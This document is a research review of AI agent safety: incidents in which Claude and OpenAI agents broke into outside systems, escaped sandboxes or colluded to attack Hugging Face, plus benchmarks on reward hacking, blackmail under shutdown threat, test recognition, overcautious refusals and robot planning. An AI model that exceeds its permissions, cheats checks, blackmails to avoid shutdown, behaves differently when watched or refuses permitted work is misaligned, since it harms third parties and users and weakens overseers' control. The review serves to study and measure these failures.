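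The edited records in these experiments already contained many steps of harmful behaviour, which may have made more of it likely, and other language models did most of the grading. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages. Still, several different methods support the same conclusion, and the model's written reasoning has misled other readers too. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

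### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic used a language model as an automated auditor to simulate exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. A second set of tasks came from ordinary programming work, and a model could succeed only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it runs.

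| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic ran the hacking exercise 150 times. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the improvement is partly due to how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. The steady decline in unsafe behaviour was in the sandbox tasks.

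These figures do not measure how often agents cause harm in normal use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a real task combines an impossible goal with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly described the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as a simulation may be harmless, or it may behave as Mythos 5 did. The test cannot distinguish these cases unless the simulation is realistic enough to fool the model.

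Anthropic did not find a single root cause in training, but it now regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained partly on tasks designed to be impossible, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and the company released it, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of the impossible tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, against 4 for the released model (lower is better). The company now thinks leaving these tasks out probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

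Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to records and staff, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October, covers a different document and relies solely on that document, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. METR (2026) also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

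### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

The Claude incidents each involved one agent working alone, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the case for METR, with access to OpenAI's records, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack reached the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

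Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together on ways to pass anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. This makes the attack a clearer example of a knowing breach than most of the Claude incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

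An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In most of these cases, from PocketOS to Hugging Face, the agent got stuck and found a way forward that nobody had approved. A login failed, a deletion proved awkward, a target vanished or a task had no solution. None of these cases required the agent to have a goal of its own. Getting stuck may make unsafe behaviour more likely, but these cases can't establish that, because agents often get stuck and the times they stopped and asked for help were not reported.

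### What incident collections can and cannot show

Several organisations collect such cases. In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both, and in five of the 44 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record of what it had done.

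A collection like this can show that a behaviour occurs and how severe it has been at a minimum, and it can give researchers details for building tests. Readers can conclude little from the total of 44 cases. Twenty-one come from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models, and only three from OpenAI's public material. Anthropic's share reflects at least in part how much it publishes. Another 18 come from METR's evaluations, where METR found more than 100 instances of cheating and kept the ones it considered most interesting. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

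Broader databases rely largely on the press and repeat its errors. The OECD incident monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has AI-generated text that reports significant data loss but not the recovery. It lists PocketOS under real estate, although the company makes car rental software. It also reports a 30-hour outage, apparently because Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news report that dates the event to "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday.

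Dates can mislead more systematically. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page dates the PyPI incident to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it, although Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests a week earlier. A chart of incidents by month would therefore partly show when companies disclosed incidents rather than when they happened.

The deeper difficulty is the missing denominator. With N uses and an incident rate r, a database contains only the share d of incidents that somebody discloses, so the expected number of entries is

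N × r × d

If the number of entries in an incident database doubles in a year, agents may be used twice as much, they may be twice as dangerous, or companies may be twice as open. The count alone is not enough to tell which. There is also good reason to think that the share of incidents reported publicly is small and uneven. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected the break-ins themselves. PocketOS became a public case because its founder wrote a long and angry post. If a firm restores a backup without telling anyone, the incident does not appear in any database.

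Developers can better estimate how often such incidents happen because they also have records of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's initial search of 141,006 runs found six in which an agent broke into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. This figure is rough because the search missed the set of records that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million records found all four incidents again and no others as severe, but it covered many kinds of work in which a break-in was never likely. The most important rate for safety is the rate among runs in which an agent was stuck and had a live connection, which could be far higher than one in 23,500.

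## How often do agents act unsafely in controlled tests?

In a controlled test, experimenters can check every run and calculate how often the agent acted unsafely. Incident databases don't allow this because they lack the total number of runs. Published rates of unsafe behaviour in controlled tests still range from under 1% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests rather than between the agents.

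### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Cleaning up the office server could be one of these tasks. The experimenters would set up a disposable copy of the server in a sandbox, give the agent a tool that runs commands, and ask it to free some space. The harmful outcome would be the loss of the exports_old folder. After each run, a scorer, here a short script, would check whether the folder still existed.

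The script would miss an agent that tried to delete the folder but mistyped the folder's name. Many benchmarks therefore also use a model judge, a second language model that reads the trajectory and labels the agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe.

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, used both. Their agents work in a sealed container with a real command line, file system, Python interpreter and web browser, plus local copies of three office websites. The agents can also message simulated colleagues and customers, played by GPT-4o, some of whom try to persuade them to do something harmful. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o produce variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. In one task, a recently fired employee asks the agent to open up the company's private code repository.

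After each run, a script checks for concrete damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent behaved safely, attempted an unsafe action, completed one, or failed before reaching the risky part of the task. The seven models are now old; the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

| Model | Unsafe according to the judge, among runs that reached the risky part | Damage found by the script, among the same runs | Runs that never reached the risky part | Unsafe according to the judge, among all runs |
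|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% | 40% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 32% | 46% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% | 41% |

Many runs never reached the risky part because the agent could not log in, navigate a website or use a tool correctly. The chance of an unsafe run is the chance of reaching the risky part multiplied by the chance of acting unsafely there. For Claude Sonnet 4, that is 0.603 × 0.491, or about 30%. An equally cautious agent that always reached the risky part would act unsafely in 49% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 looks about as safe as Claude Sonnet 3.7 across all runs, but mainly because it got stuck more often.

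The two scorers also rank the models differently. The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the three safest models, yet the script found damage in about half of their runs, compared with a third for every other model. This may be because the weaker models often attempted the harm but failed to finish it.

### Harmful requests and harmless ones

Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 30% of the tasks in which the user asked for something harmful. When the user's request was harmless and no colleague interfered, the rate was 85.7%, the highest of any model. In one task of this type, GPT-4o had to add a feature that used an outside service, and it wrote the secret access key straight into the code. As on the office server, the request itself gave the model no reason to refuse. o3-mini acted unsafely in 80.7% of tasks even when the request was openly harmful.

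The researchers chose harmless requests that had an easy but unsafe solution. Most ordinary requests have no such solution, so the 85.7% does not mean that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would do harm in most office work.

When the user meant well but a simulated colleague or customer did not, rates of unsafe behaviour ranged from 45% to 69%. Tasks involving the web browser had the highest rates of any tool, at 59% to 75%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute partly to the amount of text that web pages add to the context. Among types of harm, computer security breaches had the highest rates (72% to 86%) and spreading abusive or otherwise malicious content had the lowest. This fits what safety training has mostly covered, since abusive text is as recognisable in a chat as in an agent's task, whereas the agent can judge the fired employee's request only if it considers who is allowed to ask.

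### How reliable are model judges?

Two experts labelled a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs and agreed 94% of the time. They rated 72% of the runs unsafe, while the GPT-4.1 judge rated only 36% unsafe. The judge's labels differed from the experts' on 39% of the runs.

The judge made two main mistakes. It tended to miss agents that carried out a harmful request without saying they would. It also treated a failed login or tool error as the end of the task, even when the agent recovered and went on to do harm. The experts found that 21% of GPT-4o's runs never reached the risky part, while the judge put the share at 42%. The table's unsafe rates over all runs are therefore probably too low, though the comparison covers only one model.

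For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge rated the agent's behaviour safe in about 30% of the runs where the script found damage. Counting a run as unsafe if either the script or the judge flagged it raises the model's rate of unsafe runs from 49% to 64%.

Judges can also raise false alarms, which matter more as the true rate of misbehaviour falls. If an agent misbehaves in 0.5% of runs and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about two thirds of the flagged runs will be harmless. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks with built-in cheats that a program can detect. But a planted cheat may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents come across in real work.

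### The Agentic Misalignment scenarios

Some tests check whether a behaviour is possible at all. The best known come from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model named Alex manages email for a fictional company and can send messages without approval. It is instructed to advance American competitiveness. The emails show that the company is changing its strategy, that an executive intends to shut Alex down that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. The test checks whether the model uses the affair to blackmail the executive.

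In a second scenario, the model can leak confidential designs to an outsider who shares its goal. In a third, which the researchers describe as far more contrived, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Experimenters can remove the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals and rerun the scenario, which is one reason later studies reuse it.

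Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of test runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These percentages are almost no guide to how often agents blackmail people in practice, because the researchers deliberately removed the harmless ways for the model to achieve its goal. They knew of no such case in real use. The results show that refusal training had not ruled out blackmail in any of the five models.

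### The newest models

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means passing a task's check in a way that defeats the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that closely resembles the office server case. An agent had to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

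The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of the 20 models, at 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models whose weights anyone can download ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

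The highest score is nearly 80 times the lowest, but the scores come from only 25 scenarios. An average of 4% could mean that a model cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it has a 4% chance of cheating in each. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little, though chance cannot explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

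Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. The cheating score is also not a general measure of safety. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the tracker's prompt-injection test.

### Why rates from different tests do not compare

Claude Sonnet 4 acted unsafely in 49% of the OpenAgentSafety runs that reached the risky part of the task, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test. The twelvefold difference does not measure a change in the safety of Anthropic's models, because the tests count different behaviour in different tasks, and OpenAgentSafety leaves out runs that never reached the risky part.

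Even tests of the same behaviour can produce very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of every run by 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Since the models passed 41.5% of the time, cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. Earlier audits of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. NIST, the US standards agency that produced the 0.3% figure, cautions that its numbers show what its tool detected, not how models behave in absolute terms. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its model-based monitor may miss cases.

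The choice of tasks matters just as much. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested models on impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, and found that GPT-5-mini cheated consistently and Llama 4 Maverick rarely did.

A few words in the instructions can change how an agent behaves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that limited it to the model's own reasoning, the model did not use the engine in any of five runs. Whether the first result counts as cheating depends on whether a model trained to use tools could reasonably regard them as part of its ability, but its failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

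Rates measured on one agent may not apply to a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. A third of the agents cheated when the record was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Comparisons are most reliable between models that ran the same tasks in the same test, with the same instructions, tools and scorer. Even then, the result describes the whole agent rather than the model alone, because the surrounding program also affects what the model does.

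### Restraint or inability?

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score on most benchmarks. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with matched families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. In each family, one task looks risky but the agent has permission to do it, one looks routine but the agent lacks permission, one is plainly harmless, and one is openly harmful.

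On the office server, the risky-looking task might be an order to delete three years of records, with a file on the server showing that the owner has approved the deletion. The routine-looking task might be a request to tidy some folders, one of which belongs to a team that has not agreed to this. The wording of each request is misleading, so the agent has to find the relevant fact during the task.

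Yang and colleagues tested 17 agents on 1,000 families. The last column of the table is the sum of the two scores minus 100. A competent agent that ignored permission would score about zero in that column, no matter how readily it acted, because any gain on one task would lower its score on the other by the same amount.

| Model | Completed risky-looking tasks that it had permission for | Stayed safe on routine-looking tasks that it lacked permission for | Sum minus 100 |
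|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 28 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% | −17 |

SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, stayed safe in 79% of the forbidden tasks, but it also completed almost none of the permitted ones, so much of its apparent safety comes from being unable to do the tasks. GPT-5.5 is different because it is clearly capable of office tasks, yet it completed under 29% of the permitted work that looked risky.

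The two versions of Qwen give the best evidence that such failures come from excessive caution. The uncensored version is the same model with its tendency to refuse largely removed. It completed 90% of the permitted tasks, compared with 37% for the original, so the original was probably able to do most of them. The uncensored version also allowed about a third of the forbidden actions, up from 3%.

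The last column weights both errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. A company would usually prefer an agent that needlessly stops to ask over one that deletes another team's records. But people who keep getting needless refusals may give the agent wider permissions or switch to a less cautious model, so overcaution can also reduce safety.

The measurements have two weaknesses. A language model simulates the tools, so the agents never touch a real file system. Language models also score the runs from 0 to 3, with a pass mark of 2. Their scores were within one point of human scores in 91% of comparisons for helpfulness and 97% for safety, but one point can separate a pass from a fail.

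### What existing test sets leave out

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, examined how much three existing benchmarks miss. From each benchmark's unsafe cases they extracted short rules about what an agent must or must not do. They kept a small set that stopped the unsafe behaviour in those cases when added to the agent's instructions. Then they had a language model write new cases for the same tools, and more than 20% of these still led to unsafe actions.

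Most of the failures the researchers were looking for involve no malicious user. For example, a search for a recipient returns two people with the same name, and the agent picks one without asking. An account number may be correct when the agent looks it up but out of date by the time it makes the payment. The agent may also never check whether its last action took effect. Tool calls with wrong arguments like these are common in practice, and a benchmark built around harmful requests can easily contain none.

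The 20% is not the share of all possible failures that the benchmarks miss, because nobody can list all possible failures. An agent may also have failed a new case because it ignored a relevant rule, not because the benchmark didn't cover the case. This is a real possibility because the main experiments used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The scorer also appears to be the same specially trained judge whose verdicts differed from those of human experts on 26% of the runs in the OpenAgentSafety sample. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the number of uncovered cases kept growing as the researchers generated more tests, which is good evidence that each of these benchmarks covers only part of the risk.

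### When the model recognises the test

A test score predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its test runs as tests. If it acts unsafely at a rate t when it recognises the test and at a rate d when it does not, its score will be

qt + (1 − q)d

In one version of the blackmail scenario, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. A model with these rates that recognised 90% of its test runs as tests would resort to blackmail in about 11% of all its test runs, which is about a fifth of its rate in situations it took to be real.

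This calculation assumes that the stated belief caused the difference, but the comparison cannot show that it did. The runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's written beliefs can be a poor guide to why it acts, as Anthropic found when it replayed the PyPI attack.

Models may also recognise a test without writing that they have. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this could explain part of the improvement OpenAI reported for its Astra model. The post points out that the largest gains came in areas related to the attack on Hugging Face, while more realistic tests still showed comparable misbehaviour. This evidence is indirect, and a real improvement limited to the areas OpenAI worked on would produce much the same results.

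Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use. If the models in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises attacked only because they had recognised the simulation, the test overstates the danger. So a developer who knows only that a model often recognises tests cannot tell whether its measured rate of unsafe behaviour is too high or too low.

A model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before, so keeping test items private doesn't prevent recognition. A better check is to vary the evidence that a situation is real and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Anthropic did in its replays. If the rate of unsafe behaviour stays the same across convincing and unconvincing versions of a task, recognition probably has little effect on the score.

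## What changes when a language model controls a robot or a device?

Whether a robot's movement is safe depends on what is around the robot at the time. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an order to move forward, which is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A filter that checks only the order cannot distinguish these cases.

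### Two ways to connect a model to a machine

In one design, the language model only plans. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", it outputs a series of steps. A translation program turns each step into commands that the robot accepts, and a conventional controller works out how the motors should move. Sensors report the result, and the model plans again. An agent that operates a thermostat or a door lock through tool calls works similarly, but with fewer components between the call and its effect.

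A vision-language-action model outputs a robot's movements itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a visual encoder that converts camera images into numbers, a language model that combines these with the written instruction, and an action decoder that produces the movement. Some decoders divide the range of each movement into numbered bins, so the model can output a bin as a token, as it would a piece of a word. Others produce continuous values.

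Developers train most of these models to imitate recorded demonstrations. They adjust the weights to reduce

−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l)

where π is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated movement aₜ, given the observations so far and the instruction l. The sum has no term for harm, so a movement that misses a cup and one that hits a person can count as equally bad imitations.

A planner can misread the scene, leave out a step, put the steps in the wrong order or call a function that the robot doesn't have. Huang and colleagues report that even harmless rewording, such as "Grab the red ball off the table" instead of "Pick up the red ball from the table", can make a robot behave differently. In a vision-language-action model, a small error in one movement changes what the camera sees next, and the robot can drift into situations that no demonstration covered.

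Some of these models also output a series of movements from a single observation. If a model outputs 50 movements at a time and the robot makes 50 a second (illustrative figures), the robot moves for a full second before a new image can change its course.

The two designs also differ in what a safeguard can inspect. A planner produces a readable step, such as "water the plant", that another program can check before anything moves. A vision-language-action model produces motor commands without describing their purpose.

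### Cooking beans under three kinds of rule

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMind*, define three kinds of safety constraint on a robot's actions. Suppose a household robot has to cook beans in a pressure cooker, and it plans seven steps:

1. Put beans and water in the cooker.
2. Lock the lid.
3. Switch on the burner.
4. Wait.
5. Switch off the burner.
6. Release the pressure.
7. Open the lid.

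A factual constraint φ must hold in every state sₜ that the robot passes through. In this example, φ could be that nothing flammable touches a lit burner. If the robot leaves a dish towel lying against the burner, the plan violates φ from step 3 onwards, although each step looks fine as written.

A causal constraint p ≺ q requires action p to come before action q. For example, the robot has to release the pressure before it opens the lid, so swapping steps 6 and 7 breaks the constraint and may scald anyone nearby.

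A temporal constraint a:[t₁, t₂] requires action a to happen between times t₁ and t₂. If a burner goes on at step 3 and must go off within two steps, the robot has to switch it off at step 4 or 5. A robot that lays the table and fetches the plates first will miss that window.

All three faulty plans can end with cooked beans and an open cooker, so a test that checked only for task success would pass them.

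The definitions have gaps. They count time in steps, so "wait" is one step whether it lasts a minute or an hour. A robot could also release the pressure, lock the lid, heat the cooker again and then open it. This satisfies the causal rule because the robot released the pressure before opening the lid, even though the pressure has built up again. A factual rule that the lid never opens under pressure would catch this, if the robot can sense the pressure.

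### Rules that nobody states

An earlier benchmark, SafeAgentBench (2024), placed 750 tasks in a simulated home. *SafeMind* argues that objects in such simulators can behave unrealistically, for instance by floating in mid-air. Its own benchmark contains 5,558 samples that pair instructions with generated images. These images look more realistic but, unlike a simulator, don't respond to what the robot does.

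The table gives the share of cases in which two of the seven tested models broke no safety constraint.

| Type of task | Example | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction is hazardous | Pour hot water near the dog | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| The scene makes a harmless instruction hazardous | Turn on the microwave, which has a cat in it | 19.1% | 23.6% |
| The instruction leaves the order open or gets it wrong | Fill the pot before turning on the stove | 61.1% | 64.3% |
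| The instruction states the safety rule | Pour the oil within two steps of turning on the stove | 89.7% | 90.7% |

These older models usually followed a safety rule when the instruction included one, but rarely supplied one themselves. Among the stated rules, they broke temporal ones most often.

The program around the model made a large difference. GPT-4o averaged 37.2% on its own and 47.4% in ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. It reached 71.9% in SafeMindAgent, which looks up written cautions, such as keeping electronic devices away from water, and checks the plan and each action against them. SafeMindAgent still completed 93.8% of the tasks it was supposed to complete. But the researchers wrote its cautions from 300 of the benchmark's tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to kitchens that resemble the benchmark less. Another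 limitation is that GPT-4 judged the results.

### Does better planning make a robot safer?

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 12,279 planning tasks that can be scored without a model judge. In one of them, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot could achieve this goal by putting the knife on the table or in a drawer, but only the drawer is safe, because the child can reach the table.

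The model receives a formal description of the objects, the current state and the available actions. The description includes the fact that a child is near the table, but not that this makes it dangerous to put the knife there. The researchers keep a danger counter, d, hidden from the model. It starts at zero and rises when an action meets its danger condition. In this example, the condition is met when the knife is placed on a table with a child near it. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with d still at zero. A program checks this, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

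Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on the 1,044 tasks that a panel of models had found hardest. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced a working plan for 99.6% of them, but it produced a dangerous plan for about 28%. When GPT-5 (at its highest reasoning setting) produced a working plan, the plan was safe 81.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To separate planning from danger avoidance, the researchers use two measures. F is the share of tasks for which the model's plan works. SI is the share for which its plan avoids danger, whether or not it works. To calculate SI, the checker pretends that the conditions for each action are met and then looks at the danger counter. The share of plans that are both working and safe is close to the product of the two:

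S ≈ F × SI

The share of plans that work but are dangerous is then roughly F × (1 − SI). The safe and dangerous shares both grow with F, so a better planner produces more safe plans and, unless it also gets better at avoiding danger, more dangerous ones.

With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produced working plans for 99.3% of tasks, up from 51.5% with it off. The reported figures imply that safe plans rose from about 19% to 56% of tasks, and dangerous working plans from about 33% to 43%. The model was much more useful with reasoning on, but a robot that carried out every working plan would also have created danger more often.

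Larger models also improved F much more than SI. Among 18 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, F ran from 0.4% to 99.3%, while SI stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models scored higher on SI, at 71% to 81%. This is probably due to their training, since reasoning alone did not raise SI that far in the DeepSeek or Qwen models, but the proprietary models' developers have not published enough detail to confirm it.

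When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 task descriptions, GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but the share of its plans that were safe fell by 22.9 percentage points. Models were also worse at avoiding threats to privacy or social norms than physical dangers, perhaps because robots have no sensor for social violations such as interrupting a church service.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they call them a lower bound on failure rates in deployed systems. They reason that a real robot also has to perceive the scene correctly, but every task they used contains a danger, the main results come from the hardest tasks, and a deployed robot may have other safeguards. The comparison between planning and danger avoidance is more reliable than the percentages.

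### Noticing a hazard and handling it

The knife may have ended up on the table because the model missed the danger, or because it identified the danger and then chose a poor response. A low SI does not distinguish between these failures, but *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) scores them separately. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images from a task in progress.

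The model first has to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or continue with precautions. In the sequences, it can also fix a failure itself or call a person. It then has to explain the risk and propose a next action. For example, when a robot is about to hand someone a knife blade-first, the explanation has to mention that the blade points at the person. An answer counts as fully correct only if it passes every check that applies.

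The table covers the image sequences.

| Model | Chose the right type of response | Also identified the risk | Also proposed a suitable action | Proceeded when it should have stopped, asked or taken precautions | Held back on a harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.0% | 58.1% | 52.8% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
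| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.6% | 40.4% | 26.9% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 14.6% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

RoboBrain, a small model built for robots, proceeded with almost every request, so it almost never held back on harmless tasks. The strongest models erred toward caution. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never went ahead with a harmful request but restricted 42.1% of harmless tasks.

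On tasks that call for precautions, the models had more trouble handling the hazard than noticing it. When Claude Opus 5.5 correctly chose to take precautions, it misidentified the risk in 7.1% of cases. When it also identified the risk correctly, it still proposed an unsuitable action or too few precautions in 20.2% of cases. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 6.1% and 27.1%. These figures probably understate how often the models fail to notice hazards, because the benchmark checks a model's explanation only if the model chose the correct response, and a model that missed the hazard would often have chosen the wrong one.

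The models also differed in when they called a person. Claude Opus 5.5 handed 22.2% of the failures that the robot could have fixed to a person. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to fix 84.9% of the failures that needed a person, which is the more dangerous error if damage is still spreading.

*EmbodiSafety* asks the model to choose from a list in which most options are cautious, which may itself prompt the model to look for hazards, so these results and those of *SafeMind* do not establish that models went from reckless to overcautious in a year. The right answer is also debatable in some cases. When three other experts relabelled a sample, their majority vote matched the official response in 94.0% of the single-image tasks and 91.7% of the sequences.

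### Deliberate misuse

A person can also deliberately direct a robot to do harm. Refusal training protects less well here than in a chat, because a model can refuse in its written reply and still output the harmful commands, as Huang and colleagues describe. Checks for misuse therefore have to cover the commands as well as the reply.

Many attempts to trick a model into a harmful plan fail because the plan contains logical errors or uses functions that the robot does not have. This accidental protection will shrink as models become better planners.

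The Robot Report describes a peer-reviewed study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence and Unlawful Actions*, in which every tested model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. This shows that none of the models can be relied on as the only safeguard against such commands, but it does not show how often they fail.

### Guardrails that look at the scene

A guardrail for a robot has to assess an action together with its surroundings. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do this. EMBGuard receives a camera image and a proposed action, and outputs whether the action is risky, the type of risk and its cause. For example, if a power strip lies below a houseplant, watering the plant is risky but moving the power strip away is not.

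The researchers trained EMBGuard on 15,100 pairs of generated images and actions, then tested it on 329 photographs of real places. The larger version correctly classified 54.3% of the cases as risky or safe, close to the 55.8% of GPT-5.1 and the 58.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a smaller sample, people were right 85.6% of the time, while both versions of EMBGuard were right 50.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so matching much larger models is only weak evidence that EMBGuard works well.

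The larger models mostly failed by raising false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.3% of the safe cases as risky. In a household simulator, it caught 88.2% of the risky steps. But only about 22% of its warnings were correct, so a robot that stopped for every warning would get little done.

A correct warning is useful, however. A planning model chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when a guardrail's warning had the right type of risk and the right cause, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong.

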